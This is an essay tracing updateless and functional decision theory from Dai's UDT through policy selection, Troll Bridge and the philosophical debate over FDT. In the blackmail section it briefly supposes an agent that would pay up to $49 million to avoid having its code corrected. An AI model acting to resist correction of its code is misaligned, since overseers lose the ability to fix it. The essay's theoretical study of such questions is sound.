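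The puzzle contains no predictor. Arbital's *Absent-Minded Driver dilemma* notes that the driver's two decisions are correlated only because his memory is imperfect. The puzzle does require a source of randomness, as Scott Garrabrant, a researcher who later wrote about UDT with Demski, argued under cousin_it's post. The driver has to randomise separately at each intersection, because if he randomises once before setting out and then does the same thing at both, he can never get the 4.

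### Where the model is exact

The one-player model is exact when there is one agent with one prior and no logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts the agent could in principle compute. Several agents with the same utility function can count as one. cousin_it observed that if they all follow the group's best policy, they are in a Nash equilibrium, because none of them can improve on the highest value available to all. A reader replied that this guarantees nothing if the others have already settled on something else. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the players value the outcomes differently, so they have no single quantity to maximise unless their actions have to match, as with exact copies.

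The prior also has to cover everything that might happen. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, argues that UDT makes sense only if the agent's earlier self can foresee all possible situations. A realistic agent sometimes thinks of possibilities that its earlier self never considered, so that self cannot have chosen a policy for them.

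Within these limits, the model applies to ordinary situations. Demski and Garrabrant describe a game in which Alice receives a card that is equally likely to be high or low and may show it to Bob. Bob then states a probability p that the card is high. Alice loses p² dollars whatever the card is. Bob loses p² if the card is low and (1 − p)² if it is high, so he does best by stating what he believes. He can't see Alice's face, but he is good at working out how she thinks. They play only once, and Alice's card is low.

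If she shows it, Bob states 0 and she loses nothing. But if she is someone who shows low cards, Bob can infer that a hidden card is high, and with a high card she would lose a whole dollar. Her four policies compare as follows:

| Alice's policy | Loss with a low card | Loss with a high card | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always show** | $0 | $1 | 50¢ |
| **Show only a low card** | $0 | $1 | 50¢ |
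| **Show only a high card** | $0 | $1 | 50¢ |
| **Never show** | 25¢ | 25¢ | 25¢ |

Only the last policy leaves Bob uncertain, so he states 1/2 and Alice loses 25 cents with either card. An updateless Alice therefore hides her low card, although she could avoid any loss by showing it. Demski and Garrabrant regard the game as equivalent to counterfactual mugging. Alice gives up 25 cents when her card is low to save 75 cents when it is high, and Bob plays the role of Omega, although he is only a person who understands her well.

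Treating this as a one-player game assumes that Bob's answer follows from Alice's policy. That is reasonable as long as he only reports his beliefs. If he could instead commit, before Alice chose her policy, to stating 1 whenever she hid her card, she would do best to show a low card. Her average loss would then be 50 cents again, and Bob would lose nothing.

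## 2010 to 2017: predictors and limited time to think

The one-player model treats the agent as knowing every mathematical consequence of its prior before it picks a policy. A real agent has to compute those consequences, which takes time. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, point out that a reasoner can know the laws of logic and a program's complete source code without knowing what the program outputs, which is an example of logical uncertainty. Similarly, a person who knows how to compute π may not know whether its millionth decimal digit is odd, and she can reasonably give each answer a probability of 1/2 until she computes it.

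Dai's agent S never updates on its input, but its mathematical intuition has to run for a while before it can supply any probabilities, and those probabilities change as it runs. A statement that started at 1/2 may end at 0 or 1. The agent therefore still updates on what it computes. This does little harm when the computed facts concern digits of π, but it causes trouble when the agent can compute what somebody else will do.

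### Agent Simulates Predictor

Gary Drescher, who took part in the early discussions of UDT, devised a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor has less computing power than the agent. The predictor relies on a general understanding of how the agent makes decisions rather than simulating it. The agent, which runs UDT, can simulate the predictor step by step.

Suppose the agent computes the prediction before choosing and finds that the predictor expects it to take one box. That fact now has a probability of 1, whichever output the agent supposes S returns. Taking both boxes is then worth $1,001,000 and taking one is worth $1,000,000. If the agent had found the opposite prediction, taking both would have been worth $1,000 and taking one nothing. The agent therefore takes both boxes in either case. The predictor can work this out without any simulation, so it leaves the closed box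 empty and the agent gets $1,000. A slower agent that could not compute the prediction might have treated it as depending on its own choice, taken one box and received the million.

The agent would do well to leave the simulation alone, but UDT 1.1 has no step at which it considers whether to go on thinking. Dai had already run into this difficulty in April 2010 in two variants of Newcomb's problem, which he later reposted in *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”*. In the first, Omega simulates the agent for 10¹⁰⁰ computation steps and predicts one-boxing only if the simulation has chosen one box by then. The agent itself has 10²⁰⁰ free steps. If it uses them, Omega will have predicted two-boxing, even if the agent takes one box. In the second, the agent picks one of a million boxes, and Omega has put $1 million in every box except the one it expects the agent to pick, so the agent gains by being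 hard to predict. In both variants the payoff depends on how the agent reaches its decision as well as on the decision itself, but a table of inputs and outputs includes only the decision.

### A demand for nine dollars

Soares and Fallenstein describe a bargaining game, which they credit to Vladimir Slepnev, in which foresight costs a player money. A human and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number of dollars they wrote down. Otherwise both receive nothing. Every pair that adds up to exactly 10 is a Nash equilibrium, so the players face a problem of equilibrium selection.

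The human doesn't know how UDT works in detail, but he has heard that the agent is a very powerful predictor. He reasons that if he writes 9, the agent will foresee this and write 1, so he writes 9. The agent simulates him, learns that he has written 9, and finds that 1 is the only number that will earn it anything. The agent gets $1, and the human, who couldn't have simulated anyone, gets $9.

The human has moved first by Schelling's definition of order, because the agent knows his number when it picks its own. The LessWrong user Gram_Stone made the similarity to Chicken easier to see in *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, which shrinks the pot to $3. Demanding $2 is like going straight, and demanding $1 is like swerving. The predictor doesn't have to be perfect. If it foresees a demand for $2 with probability p, and concedes when it does, the demand earns $2p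 on average, which is more than the safe $1 whenever p is above 1/2.

Readers of that post disagreed about whether the human had committed himself to anything. One held that he had simply made a move. Another replied that the equivalent of a commitment was his working out the best strategy against a perfect predictor, not the move itself, because this reasoning narrowed what the other player thought he might do. The second view explains the payoffs better. It also shows how the human differs from Schelling's house buyer, who needed a contract because he would otherwise have been tempted to pay more. The human has no wish to change his 9 once the agent has settled on 1.

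The agent could have done better with a policy of writing 5 whatever it foresaw. A human who understood that policy would write 5 too. But the agent would have to settle on the policy before computing the human's number, or at least without using the result. If it did and the human still expected it to give way, both would get nothing.

### Blackmail

A policy of refusing can also stop people from making demands. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate this with an artificial agent that trades on the stock market. There is a 0.4% chance of a scandal at a company it has invested in, which would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher, who can predict the agent perfectly from its source code, finds out whether the scandal is going to happen. She sends the agent a message asking for $100 million in just two cases: there is no scandal and the agent would pay, or there is a scandal and it would refuse.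 The message explains this procedure but doesn't reveal which case holds. The agent's losses under each policy are as follows:

| | No scandal (99.6%) | Scandal (0.4%) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pays when asked** | Message, loses $100 million | No message, loses $150 million | $100.2 million |
| **Refuses when asked** | No message, loses nothing | Message, loses $150 million | $0.6 million |

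The paper calls this evidential blackmail because it works on evidential decision theorists. Such an agent conditions on having received the message. If it pays, there is no scandal and it loses $100 million. If it refuses, there is a scandal and it loses $150 million. So it pays, although paying doesn't affect whether there is a scandal. The researcher knows this and sends the message in 996 cases out of 1,000. An updateless agent compares the average result of each policy and refuses, so the researcher writes to it only when there is a scandal.

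Causal decision theorists refuse in this case but give in to a different blackmailer. He can release a computer virus that will cost him and the agent at least $150 million each unless the agent pays him $100 million within a day. He will release it only if he is confident that the agent will pay. Once the virus is out, paying is cheaper, so a causal decision theorist pays, and the blackmailer can count on that. He never releases the virus if the agent's policy is to refuse.

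A causal decision theorist who expected the blackmail would rewrite its code to refuse to pay, if it could do so before the blackmailer obtained a copy. If he already has the original code, it sees no point in changing, because nothing it does now can causally affect his copy. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that it might even pay up to $49 million to avoid having its code corrected. A UDT agent refuses to pay the blackmailer because it treats his reasoning about the old code as another computation of its own decision.

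They also give a procedure by which the agent could reach that decision, which replaces Dai's unspecified mathematical intuition with a search for proofs. The agent lists the possible outcomes from best to worst, here 0, −100 and −150. Starting with the best outcome, it looks for a proof that some policy would lead to it, and adopts the first policy for which it finds one. If it finds none, it moves on to the next outcome. There is no proof that paying leads to 0, but there is a proof that refusing does, because the blackmailer runs the same reasoning and would foresee the refusal. The agent therefore refuses.

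The procedure is precise, but it requires a machine that can decide whether a proof exists, and it evaluates impossible actions badly because in logic a false statement implies everything. If the agent is a program that always outputs "low", one can prove that outputting "medium" would lead to the best outcome, because the program never outputs "medium". Soares and Fallenstein noted that a UDT agent reasoning about itself avoids this error. If it proved that it would not choose some policy, it would then choose that policy, so it cannot find such a proof if its logic is consistent. They still doubted that logical implication was the right way to work out what would happen if an agent acted differently.

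### UDT 2

In January 2011 Dai proposed that an agent should also choose how long to think. His example was a Prisoner's Dilemma between two UDT agents, one with 10¹⁰⁰ computation steps and the other with far more. The faster agent is likely to simulate the slower one while working out the consequences of its own choice. Once it has proved what the slower agent does, it treats that action as fixed and defects. Dai called this "unintentional simulation", since the faster agent loses the chance of cooperation by thinking thoroughly.

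He thought that the slow agent should turn itself into a new program, K. This program simulates both original agents and cooperates only if each of them turns itself into K within a time limit. If the fast agent then proves that the slow one becomes K, it can prove that the slow one will defect unless the fast one becomes K too. The fast agent therefore becomes K, and both cooperate.

UDT 1.0 chooses an output, and UDT 1.1 chooses a map from inputs to outputs. UDT 2 chooses a program to become and the number of steps to take before becoming it. Dai suggested letting the mathematical intuition run and interrupting it at intervals. At each interruption, the agent estimates the expected utility of becoming each possible program at that moment. One of these programs is "think for another period and ask again". When a different program has the highest estimate, the agent becomes that program and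 stops deliberating.

Dai believed that this would solve Agent Simulates Predictor and his own two variants, though he skipped the details. It would also handle the two copies who have to pick different options. If each regards its own choice of program as correlated with the other's, both can become the program that returns A on input 1 and B otherwise, without any built-in instruction to ignore their inputs. But he could not formulate the theory exactly, and when he reposted the message he wrote that he was not very happy with it. The design is demanding because the agent has to judge the consequences of becoming each possible program before its own calculations reveal the predictor's answer.

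### What it would mean to be updateless about logic

By 2017, researchers were calling the missing property logical updatelessness. An agent that has it acts on the policy it would have chosen before working out certain logical facts. The usual test case is counterfactual mugging with a digit of π in place of the coin. An odd millionth digit counts as heads, which is when Omega asks for the money, and an even digit counts as tails. An agent that hasn't yet computed the digit prefers the policy of paying, just as it would with a coin. Once it finds that the digit is odd, it knows that the case in which it would have been paid is logically impossible, whereas a coin that fell heads could have fallen tails.

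*A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* explains why one design that bases the choice of policy on a part of the agent given no mathematics does not work. A universal inductor predicts a sequence by favouring continuations that a short program could produce. A short program can print the digits of π, while a sequence that matches π for a long time and then departs from it needs a longer one. A powerful inductor therefore correctly predicts the later digits from the earlier ones, including the digit the design was meant to keep from it, even without information about which mathematical theory applies.

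In *Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem* (October 2017), Garrabrant instead traced the difficulty to delegation. In the models where UDT works, the agent knows all of logic from the start and learns only by observation. Its earliest self can write out a complete policy, and its later selves only need to look up their actions. An agent that learns logic becomes more capable over time, and its earliest self could not write a table covering every mathematical fact it might discover. It has to choose a complicated program to run later, which means handing control to a more powerful successor that it does not understand. Garrabrant compared this to a person who designs an AI system smarter than himself and wants it to keep serving his purposes.

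### Choosing early how to use what one learns later

In December 2017, Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* proposed what he called a "dirty trick" for getting around these problems. The agent thinks briefly and uses what it has learned to choose a policy. It then thinks for much longer, and the policy determines what it does with the results.

Demski's agent reasons with a logical inductor, which can be pictured as a market in shares that each pay $1 if a particular mathematical statement is true. The price of a share, between 0 and 1, serves as the probability of the statement. The traders are programs with limited running time, and a theorem prover gradually establishes which statements are true. The inductor sets prices so that no trader can make unlimited profits from a limited stake. If a trader could detect a pattern of errors in the prices, it could keep profiting from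 them, so the pattern has to disappear in the long run. Shares in "the millionth digit of π is odd" can trade at about 1/2 until some trader has had time to compute the digit.

The agent faces a series of decision problems numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and for problem n it can run the market until time n. It stops first at a much earlier time, f(n), which we can call m. Demski's example is f(n) = log(n). The agent then follows these three rules:

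- **bestₙ** = the policy p in Πₙ that maximises Eₘ[U(x) | f(x) = m and policy(x) = p]
- **policyₙ** = a random member of Πₙ if exploring, and otherwise bestₙ
- **A(n)** = policyₙ(Pₙ)

Pₙ is the state of the market at time n, meaning all its prices. Πₙ is the set of policies under consideration, each a program that takes a market state and returns an action. U is utility, Eₘ is an expected value calculated from the prices at the early time m, and A(n) is the action the agent finally takes. The first rule uses the early prices to pick a policy, and the third applies that policy to the late prices.

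The first rule uses x in place of n because n may be so long that nobody is yet trading statements about it at time m. The early market therefore evaluates policies for an unspecified problem x, given only that f(x) = m. If f is the base-2 logarithm rounded down, problem 1,000,000 has m = 19, and so does every problem from 524,288 to 1,048,575. The early market estimates which policy would do best across problems like these, and the policy can look up the true n later.

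The second rule makes the agent explore. Without it, an agent offered $5 or $10 might start with the false belief that taking the $10 would be a disaster, and never learn otherwise because it never takes the $10. With occasional random choices, whose timing the early market cannot predict, the agent learns what its policies lead to and ends up taking the $10. The set Πₙ also has to grow slowly. If it grew fast, it would contain many policies whose values the market had estimated badly, and the policy with the highest estimate would tend to be overrated. When the set grows slowly enough, traders have time to spot this pattern and profit by betting against the top-rated policies, which lowers their estimates.

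One available policy is to take whichever action has the highest expected utility by the late prices, which is ordinary updating. The agent chooses this policy when it has the highest expected utility by the early prices. In the mugging with a digit of π, the early prices leave the digit uncertain as long as computing it is too hard for the market at time f(n), so the agent picks the policy of paying instead. If it later computes the digit and finds that it is odd, it still follows that policy.

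The researcher Stuart Armstrong asked whether the agent could look out for muggings at the beginning and decide at once what to do about them. Demski answered that the market's first prices are too poor for the agent to recognise a mugging. He also thought it a mistake to sort information into what to use and what to ignore, because a policy can respond to any piece of information in whatever way is best, including by ignoring it.

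The agent now does well in Agent Simulates Predictor if the predictor runs its own market until a time g(n) that is later than f(n) but earlier than n. The predictor can then work out the agent's policy, which the agent chose before it could know the prediction. Suppose the predictor puts in $1,000,000 multiplied by the probability it assigns to the agent taking one box. An agent that takes one box with probability q expects 1,000,000q + 1,000(1 − q), which is highest at q = 1, so it always takes one box. If the predictor instead puts in the full million whenever that probability is at least 95%, the agent will take one box just over 95% of the time and otherwise take both, gaining an extra $1,000. If g(n) were earlier than f(n), the early market could already contain the prediction, and the old failure would return. The designer therefore has to know something about the predictor when choosing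 f.

XOR blackmail has the same structure as evidential blackmail. A predictor sends a letter demanding money if exactly one of two things is true: a rare disaster is about to happen, or the agent will pay on receiving the letter. ("XOR" means "exactly one of the two".) The predictor learns what the agent would do by giving the letter to a simulated copy of the agent, whether or not it sends a real one. According to the agent's early probability estimates, disaster is equally likely under every policy and paying only adds a cost, so the agent adopts a policy of refusing.

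In all these cases the agent uses ordinary conditional probabilities. It needs no theory of what would happen if it acted differently, because at time f(n) its action and the facts that depend on it are both still uncertain, and the prices can reflect the connection between them. Demski and Garrabrant treat the lack of such a theory as a central obstacle for agents that are part of their environment, since these agents cannot view the world as a function that takes their action as input. An early market state provides something close to that function, but different stopping times provide different functions, and Demski saw no basis for calling any of them the correct one.

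The method depends on what information the early state contains. Demski imagines a creator who runs an agent only after checking that it will plant flowers. The agent finds planting a nuisance but would rather plant than never have existed. It will choose to plant if it picks its policy before it can tell whether it exists. If its starting information includes facts about itself or readings from its senses, it can immediately infer that it exists, and it no longer has a reason to plant.

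Demski was less sure about games between two such agents. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, he thought each might cooperate with a probability slightly above the one it assigned to the other's cooperation. This gives the other player a reason to cooperate and pushes both towards full cooperation. This pair of policies is not an equilibrium, because a player facing such an opponent does better by cooperating a little less. Demski saw a resemblance to Howard's hierarchy of responses to responses, though he thought reproducing it would take several stages of policy selection. He also expected a very different result if the two agents had different functions f, with one fixing its policy earlier in its reasoning than the other.

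### Troll Bridge

Policy selection fails on a problem that Sam Eisenstat discovered. An agent can wade through a stream, which is worth 5, or cross a bridge, which is worth 10. If the agent crosses because it is exploring, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets 0. If it crosses because it thinks crossing is best, it will be safe, so it seems that the agent should cross.

Call the statement "if the agent crosses, it gets 0" the gloomy statement. The agent can reason as follows:

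1. Suppose that by time f(n) the theorem prover has proved the gloomy statement.
2. The early prices will reflect the proof, so the best policy will be to wade.
3. If the agent crosses all the same, it must be exploring, and the troll blows up the bridge.
4. So if the gloomy statement is provable, it is true.

Löb's theorem now applies. If a formal system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then the system can prove the statement itself. The agent therefore proves that crossing would end badly, and it stays off the bridge. It crosses only when it is exploring, and then the troll blows up the bridge, so its experience seems to confirm the proof.

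Choosing a slower f only postpones this, because the early market will eventually find the proof as long as f keeps growing. In *Troll Bridge* (2019), a fuller account of the problem, Demski describes an agent with a logical inductor that may cross safely for a long time, apparently learning that the bridge is sound, and then one day discovers the proof and stops. A similar agent would refuse to cross even if the explosion reduced its utility by only a millionth of a unit, because it is certain that crossing would lead to the explosion. A simple learning program that does no logical reasoning could keep crossing forever if it started out optimistic. As with Drescher's predictor, being able to prove more leaves the agent worse off.

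Demski had not checked the 2017 argument in detail, and he left the proof for logical inductors out of the 2019 account as well. The AI researcher Paul Christiano doubted the argument and suggested working through a market in which one trader starts with 90% of the money and is determined to cross. Demski replied that if prices jump to 1 as soon as a statement is proved, such a trader would be ruined at once. He conceded that the argument might fail for an inductor whose prices move quickly, but not immediately, towards what has been proved.

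Some readers did not think the agent was making a mistake. One paraphrased its reasoning as follows. If the agent crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea. That would mean proving its own logic consistent, which only an inconsistent logic can do, so it had better not cross. Demski answered that a chess player who wants to know what would follow from a move should not begin by assuming that she would have to be mad to make it. Otherwise she might avoid a good move only because it looks mad, and it would look mad only because she avoids it. This seems right as a criticism of how the agent evaluates crossing, but it leaves open how the agent should evaluate it instead. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski still called the problem "real and concerning", though he thought there were ways out. One is to loosen the link between proofs and beliefs, but he found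 this unprincipled because anyone who cared only about accurate beliefs would see tightening the link as an improvement.

### How early to choose

Christiano also asked what policy selection achieved that UDT 2 did not. Demski could not name a problem that only policy selection would solve. He said its advantage was that he could define it precisely, with f setting how updateless the agent is. UDT 2 had left the agent to find the right moment to stop thinking, whereas in policy selection the designer fixes that moment in advance.

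A slow-growing f keeps the agent ignorant for longer, so it will pay in muggings based on easier calculations and cooperate with weaker predictors. But it chooses policies using prices that few traders have had time to correct, and it takes longer to reach sensible policies. A fast-growing f gives the agent better beliefs when it chooses, but also makes it more likely to already know the fact it would have wanted to leave open. Demski's results describe the limit as n goes to infinity, so they do not help choose f for a particular problem. He thought it would be surprising if there were a principled way to find the right balance, but also surprising if nothing formal could be said about it. *Doubts about Updatelessness*, written after a discussion with him, questions whether an agent can achieve more than the partial updatelessness that policy selection provides.

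The agent also cannot revise its policy by thinking longer about which one to use. Demski suspected, but did not prove, that it would at least not want to switch to another policy that runs equally fast, since it could consult the late prices to see what the other policy would do, and then do that. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) sketched results on when agents that maximise expected utility, including several versions of updateless ones, keep their properties over time.

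Years after the original post, the AI researcher Richard Ngo suggested adding a stage. The agent would stop at time f(f(n)) to decide how to use the market at f(n), then use that market to decide how to act on the market at n. With the logarithm from before, the market at time 4 would direct the one at 19, which would direct the one at 1,000,000. Demski preferred to look for a way to respect human intuitions about which facts to be updateless about, because mistakes in either direction can be serious. An AI system that is too updateless may let beings that we do not think exist govern its behaviour, since its early beliefs still give weight to worlds that further thought would rule out. One that updates too much may lose the chance to cooperate with distant agents who reason as it does.

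Martín Soto had tried adding such stages in joint work. His *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) argues that updateless agents would probably do worse on average in complex environments. He agreed that the stages can help in particular cases, since each one gives some further protection against learning the wrong thing too soon. But the agent still has to make the first stage's choice while its beliefs are poor, and adding stages only pushes that choice earlier. Soto considered the general problem unsolvable. The agent has to choose after updating on enough information but before updating on too much, which requires knowing exactly which information to use. To know that, it must either have already thought about all of the information or have started, by luck, with the right prior. He concluded that designers should study the priors people actually have and the situations their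 agents are likely to meet.

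## Since 2017: is choosing a policy the same as deciding what to do?

Soto doubted that an agent could find the best policy. Philosophers have argued more about cases where the best policy is obvious and the difficulty is in following it. Derek Parfit's hitchhiker is a standard example. A woman has run out of water in a desert and will die unless a driver takes her to town. He will do it if she gives him $1,000 on arrival. He cares only about money and reads people well, so he leaves behind anyone who wouldn't pay. A policy of paying therefore saves her life, but once she is in town she could walk away, and paying would only lose her $1,000.

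UDT tells her to pay. Philosophers had been arguing since the 1980s about whether such an act is rational.

### Constrained maximisation, resolute choice and binding

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier compared two kinds of people. A straightforward maximiser does whatever benefits her most at each moment. A constrained maximiser cooperates with people she expects to cooperate, even when she could gain by cheating them, and treats everyone else as a straightforward maximiser would. Gauthier assumed that people can partly read each other's dispositions but make mistakes.

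Suppose these people play the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs given earlier, and half of them are constrained maximisers. Two constrained maximisers recognise each other with probability p, in which case they cooperate and get 3 each. Otherwise they both defect and get 2 each. A constrained maximiser who meets a straightforward one mistakes him for one of her own kind with probability q, in which case she gets 0 and he gets 4. Otherwise they get 2 each. On average, a constrained maximiser gets 2 + p/2 − q and a straightforward one gets 2 + q, so the constrained disposition does better if p is more than four times q.

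Gauthier then argued that if it is rational to have the disposition, it is also rational to cooperate when the disposition calls for it. Parfit had rejected this kind of inference in 1984, with an example he took from Schelling. A robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, so that threats no longer work on him. It is rational for him to take the drug, even though he then acts irrationally under its influence.

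Gauthier later moderated his position. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), he held that carrying out a plan is rational only if the agent can expect to do better by it than if she had never adopted it. The hitchhiker passes this test, because she is $1,000 poorer but alive. A person whose threat has failed does not pass, since she would be better off if she had never made it. The test, which UDT lacks, also implies that a woman who faces counterfactual mugging should keep her $100 once the coin has landed heads.

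Edward McClennen, in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), distinguished two ways of dealing with a foreseeable change of mind. A sophisticated chooser predicts what she will want later and considers only plans that she will carry out. She may bind herself in advance, as Ulysses did when he ordered his crew to tie him to the mast. A resolute chooser adopts the best plan and carries it out because she adopted it. If a binding contract costs $50, a sophisticated hitchhiker pays $1,050 in total to reach town, while a resolute one pays $1,000. McClennen argued that resolute choosers do better by their own standards. To defend resolute choice, he had to reject separability, the principle that an agent should choose in the remaining part of a decision tree as if the tree had started there. Backward induction depends on this principle.

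Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne defended the other side in 2004. In one of their puzzles, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one by one, faster and faster, so that he finishes in a finite time. Eve wants to eat as much as she can, but she wants even more to stay in Eden, and God will expel her if she eats infinitely many pieces. A single piece never makes the difference between a finite and an infinite number, so she is always better off eating it, whatever she does about the others. If she follows this reasoning for every piece, she eats them all and God expels her.

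They concluded that Eve makes no mistake at any step. If she can bind herself to stop after a million pieces, she should. If she can't, she suffers because she lacks that power, not because she is irrational. On this view, binding oneself is a different decision from choosing afresh without being bound. In 2010 Christopher Meacham proposed a theory that removes this difference by telling agents to act as they would have bound themselves to act.

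### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares presented functional decision theory (FDT) to philosophers in 2017. It treats a decision as the output of a mathematical function that other people or machines may also compute. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025), a defence of the theory, illustrates this with a calculator. Someone who correctly predicts that it will show 76 for 34 + 42 has computed the same function as the calculator. Similarly, a predictor may compute the agent's decision function. An agent following FDT considers what would happen if this function had a different output, and so takes one box in Newcomb's problem.

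*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) points out that the original FDT, like UDT 1.0 but unlike UDT 1.1, selects only the output for the agent's current observation. FDT also differs from UDT in that it evaluates an output by changing it in a diagram of what depends on what, whereas Dai left that evaluation to mathematical intuition. Because neither theory conditions on what the agent has observed, much of the criticism of FDT also applies to UDT.

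### Schwarz: a good disposition and a bad act

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal and later published his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). He starts from a view that Parfit would have recognised, that in some situations it is better to be irrational. Suppose a man has committed an indiscretion that would ruin him if it became known, and a blackmailer will keep quiet for a single payment of $1. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, though not infallible, and the man knows he will never face such a demand again. Under FDT, he should refuse, because people who refuse seldom get blackmailed. Schwarz replied that this is irrelevant to a man who already faces the demand and can no longer avoid it.

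He admitted that neither side could prove its verdict from neutral premises, so he examined the claim that FDT agents do better. If a causal decision theorist and an FDT agent both face the blackmailer, the first loses $1 and the second is ruined. Over their whole lives, the FDT agent may do better because she rarely gets blackmailed. An engineer designing an agent to maximize its lifetime earnings would compare whole lives. Even then, the answer depends on the environment, which might contain somebody who punishes FDT agents.

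A reader objected that FDT agents face situations where they do badly less often than situations where they do well. Schwarz answered that a better test would compare results across a wide range of decision problems, regardless of how the agent came to face them, but said he could not prove it was better. Much of the dispute is about which test to use. An updateless agent weights each situation by its probability under the agent's prior and policy, so a situation that the policy makes rare counts for little, whereas Schwarz's test gives it no less weight than any other.

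Schwarz also suggested making an agent resist blackmail by changing what it wants. A causal decision theorist with enough pride would rather be ruined than pay, and one who cared about her twin would cooperate with that twin in a Prisoner's Dilemma. He thought this would be the better design for a world like ours, where Newcomb's problem practically never comes up. But it doesn't help an agent that lacks these concerns, and he conceded that purely selfish agents might do better over their lives with FDT.

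In another of his cases, a man is deciding whether to have children. He knows that having them would make him miserable, but he believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended having no children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather live miserably than not at all. FDT therefore recommends having children. The case resembles Demski's example of the agent whose creator runs it only if it will plant flowers. FDT agents who face this choice have worse lives than causal decision theorists who do, but if the man's father had reasoned like a causal decision theorist, the man would probably not exist.

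### The Bomb

The philosopher William MacAskill gives a stark version of the objection in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), with a case he calls Bomb. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb, and an agent who takes it will burn slowly to death. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. A predictor who died long ago simulated the agent. She put the bomb in Left if the simulation chose Right, and put nothing there if it chose Left. She makes one mistake in a trillion trillion (10²⁴) cases. She wrote a note saying that she had predicted Right. The agent is the last person in the universe and will never face another prediction.

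Let L be the amount in dollars at which the agent values her life. Her two policies for what to do on seeing the bomb compare as follows:

| Policy | Predictor is right | Predictor is wrong | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Take Left** | No bomb, loses nothing | Bomb, dies | L/10²⁴ |
| **Take Right** | Bomb, loses $100 | No bomb, loses at most $100 | About $100 |

Taking Left is the better policy unless she values her life, L, at more than 10²⁶ dollars, which is nearly a trillion times the world's annual economic output. If L is $10 million, the policy costs her an average of 10⁻¹⁷ dollars. But she can see the bomb, so if she follows the policy now, she will certainly die to save $100.

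Causal and evidential decision theorists both take Right. MacAskill concluded that FDT violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, which says that an agent who is certain of each action's outcome should choose the action with the highest utility. He thought any plausible decision theory had to satisfy this principle.

The calculation assumes that the simulated agent also saw a bomb in Left, but one commenter noticed that the story doesn't specify this. If the simulated agent saw an empty box, the predictor learned only what the agent does in that case. The agent's choice on seeing a bomb then has no effect on the prediction, so UDT also recommends taking Right.

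In the discussion below MacAskill's critique, Demski defended the choice of Left. He argued that a decision problem should specify how agents come to face it, and that agents should be judged using the probabilities this procedure gives. About one in 10²⁴ agents with the policy of taking Left will find a bomb. Demski compared her, if she complains that her policy was irrational, to a gambler who loses a bet at odds of a trillion trillion to one in her favour and then calls the bet unwise.

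The comparison is weak in one respect, because the gambler's money is gone once the dice have landed, while the agent in front of the bomb can still pay $100 to leave. She is more like a gambler who has lost but could walk out without paying. In another defender's example of such a gamble, a predictor offers a fair coin toss that wins $2 or loses $1, but he pays winners only if he predicts that they would have paid had they lost. People who would pay gain 50 cents on average, and the rest gain nothing. Under Guaranteed Payoffs, a gambler who loses should keep her dollar, just as the hitchhiker should keep her $1,000.

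Anyone who thinks the hitchhiker should pay must therefore reject Guaranteed Payoffs as a general rule, but they need not endorse taking Left. By Gauthier's later test, the hitchhiker should pay because she is better off than if she had never adopted the plan. The agent facing the bomb would be far worse off by taking Left, so she should take Right. The defenders' examples show that MacAskill's principle needs an argument, but they don't show that it is always rational to follow the policy that is best by the prior.

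Left is the best policy only because the predictor is so accurate. If the predictor were wrong once in 100 cases, Right would be the better policy for an agent who valued her life at more than $10,000. Suppose instead that the agent thinks there is a one in 1,000 chance that the predictor merely guessed. The chance of a mistake is then about one in 2,000, and she should take Right if she values her life at more than $200,000. The case requires near-certainty, which is hard to imagine with a bomb in view, and this may be part of why Left seems absurd. But MacAskill is entitled to stipulate that near-certainty, and the disagreement remains when he does.

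If there had never been a predictor, Demski's agent would also take Right. UDT therefore gives different answers in two situations where the agent's actions have the same effects from now on. Demski accepted this because he regards them as different decision problems, with different priors. MacAskill thinks that once the agent can see the bomb, it no longer matters that the box might have been empty.

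Another difficulty is a selfish agent who might be the simulation. If she is, she will stop existing whatever she chooses, and if she is real, taking Left kills her, so she has reason to take Right. The commenter who described her thought UDT couldn't represent her values, because it assigns utility to histories of the world without marking which person in them is "me". Another commenter replied that she would have committed to Left before opening her eyes. The first answered that she had made no such commitment, which returns to the distinction between binding oneself and choosing afresh.

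MacAskill also suspected that an agent who judges by the prior would ignore what she learns. If she expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but then tasted both and preferred hummus, he thought she would still have to choose avocado. Demski replied that the best policy by the prior is to choose whichever she prefers after tasting them, just as the best policy in the umbrella example depends on the clouds.

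### Updating and dependence are separate issues

MacDermott and colleagues distinguish two choices that FDT combines. They represent a decision problem as a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects, and give each variable a second node for the mechanism that determines it. The mechanism behind an action is the agent's policy. In Newcomb's problem, an arrow runs to the prediction from the policy but not from the action.

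They write do(…) for an intervention, which sets a variable from outside and cuts it off from its usual causes. With A for the action, O for the observation and S for the policy, causal decision theory has an updateful and an updateless version:

- **Updateful:** choose the action a that maximises E[U | do(A = a), O = o].
- **Updateless:** choose the policy π that maximises E[U | do(S = π)].

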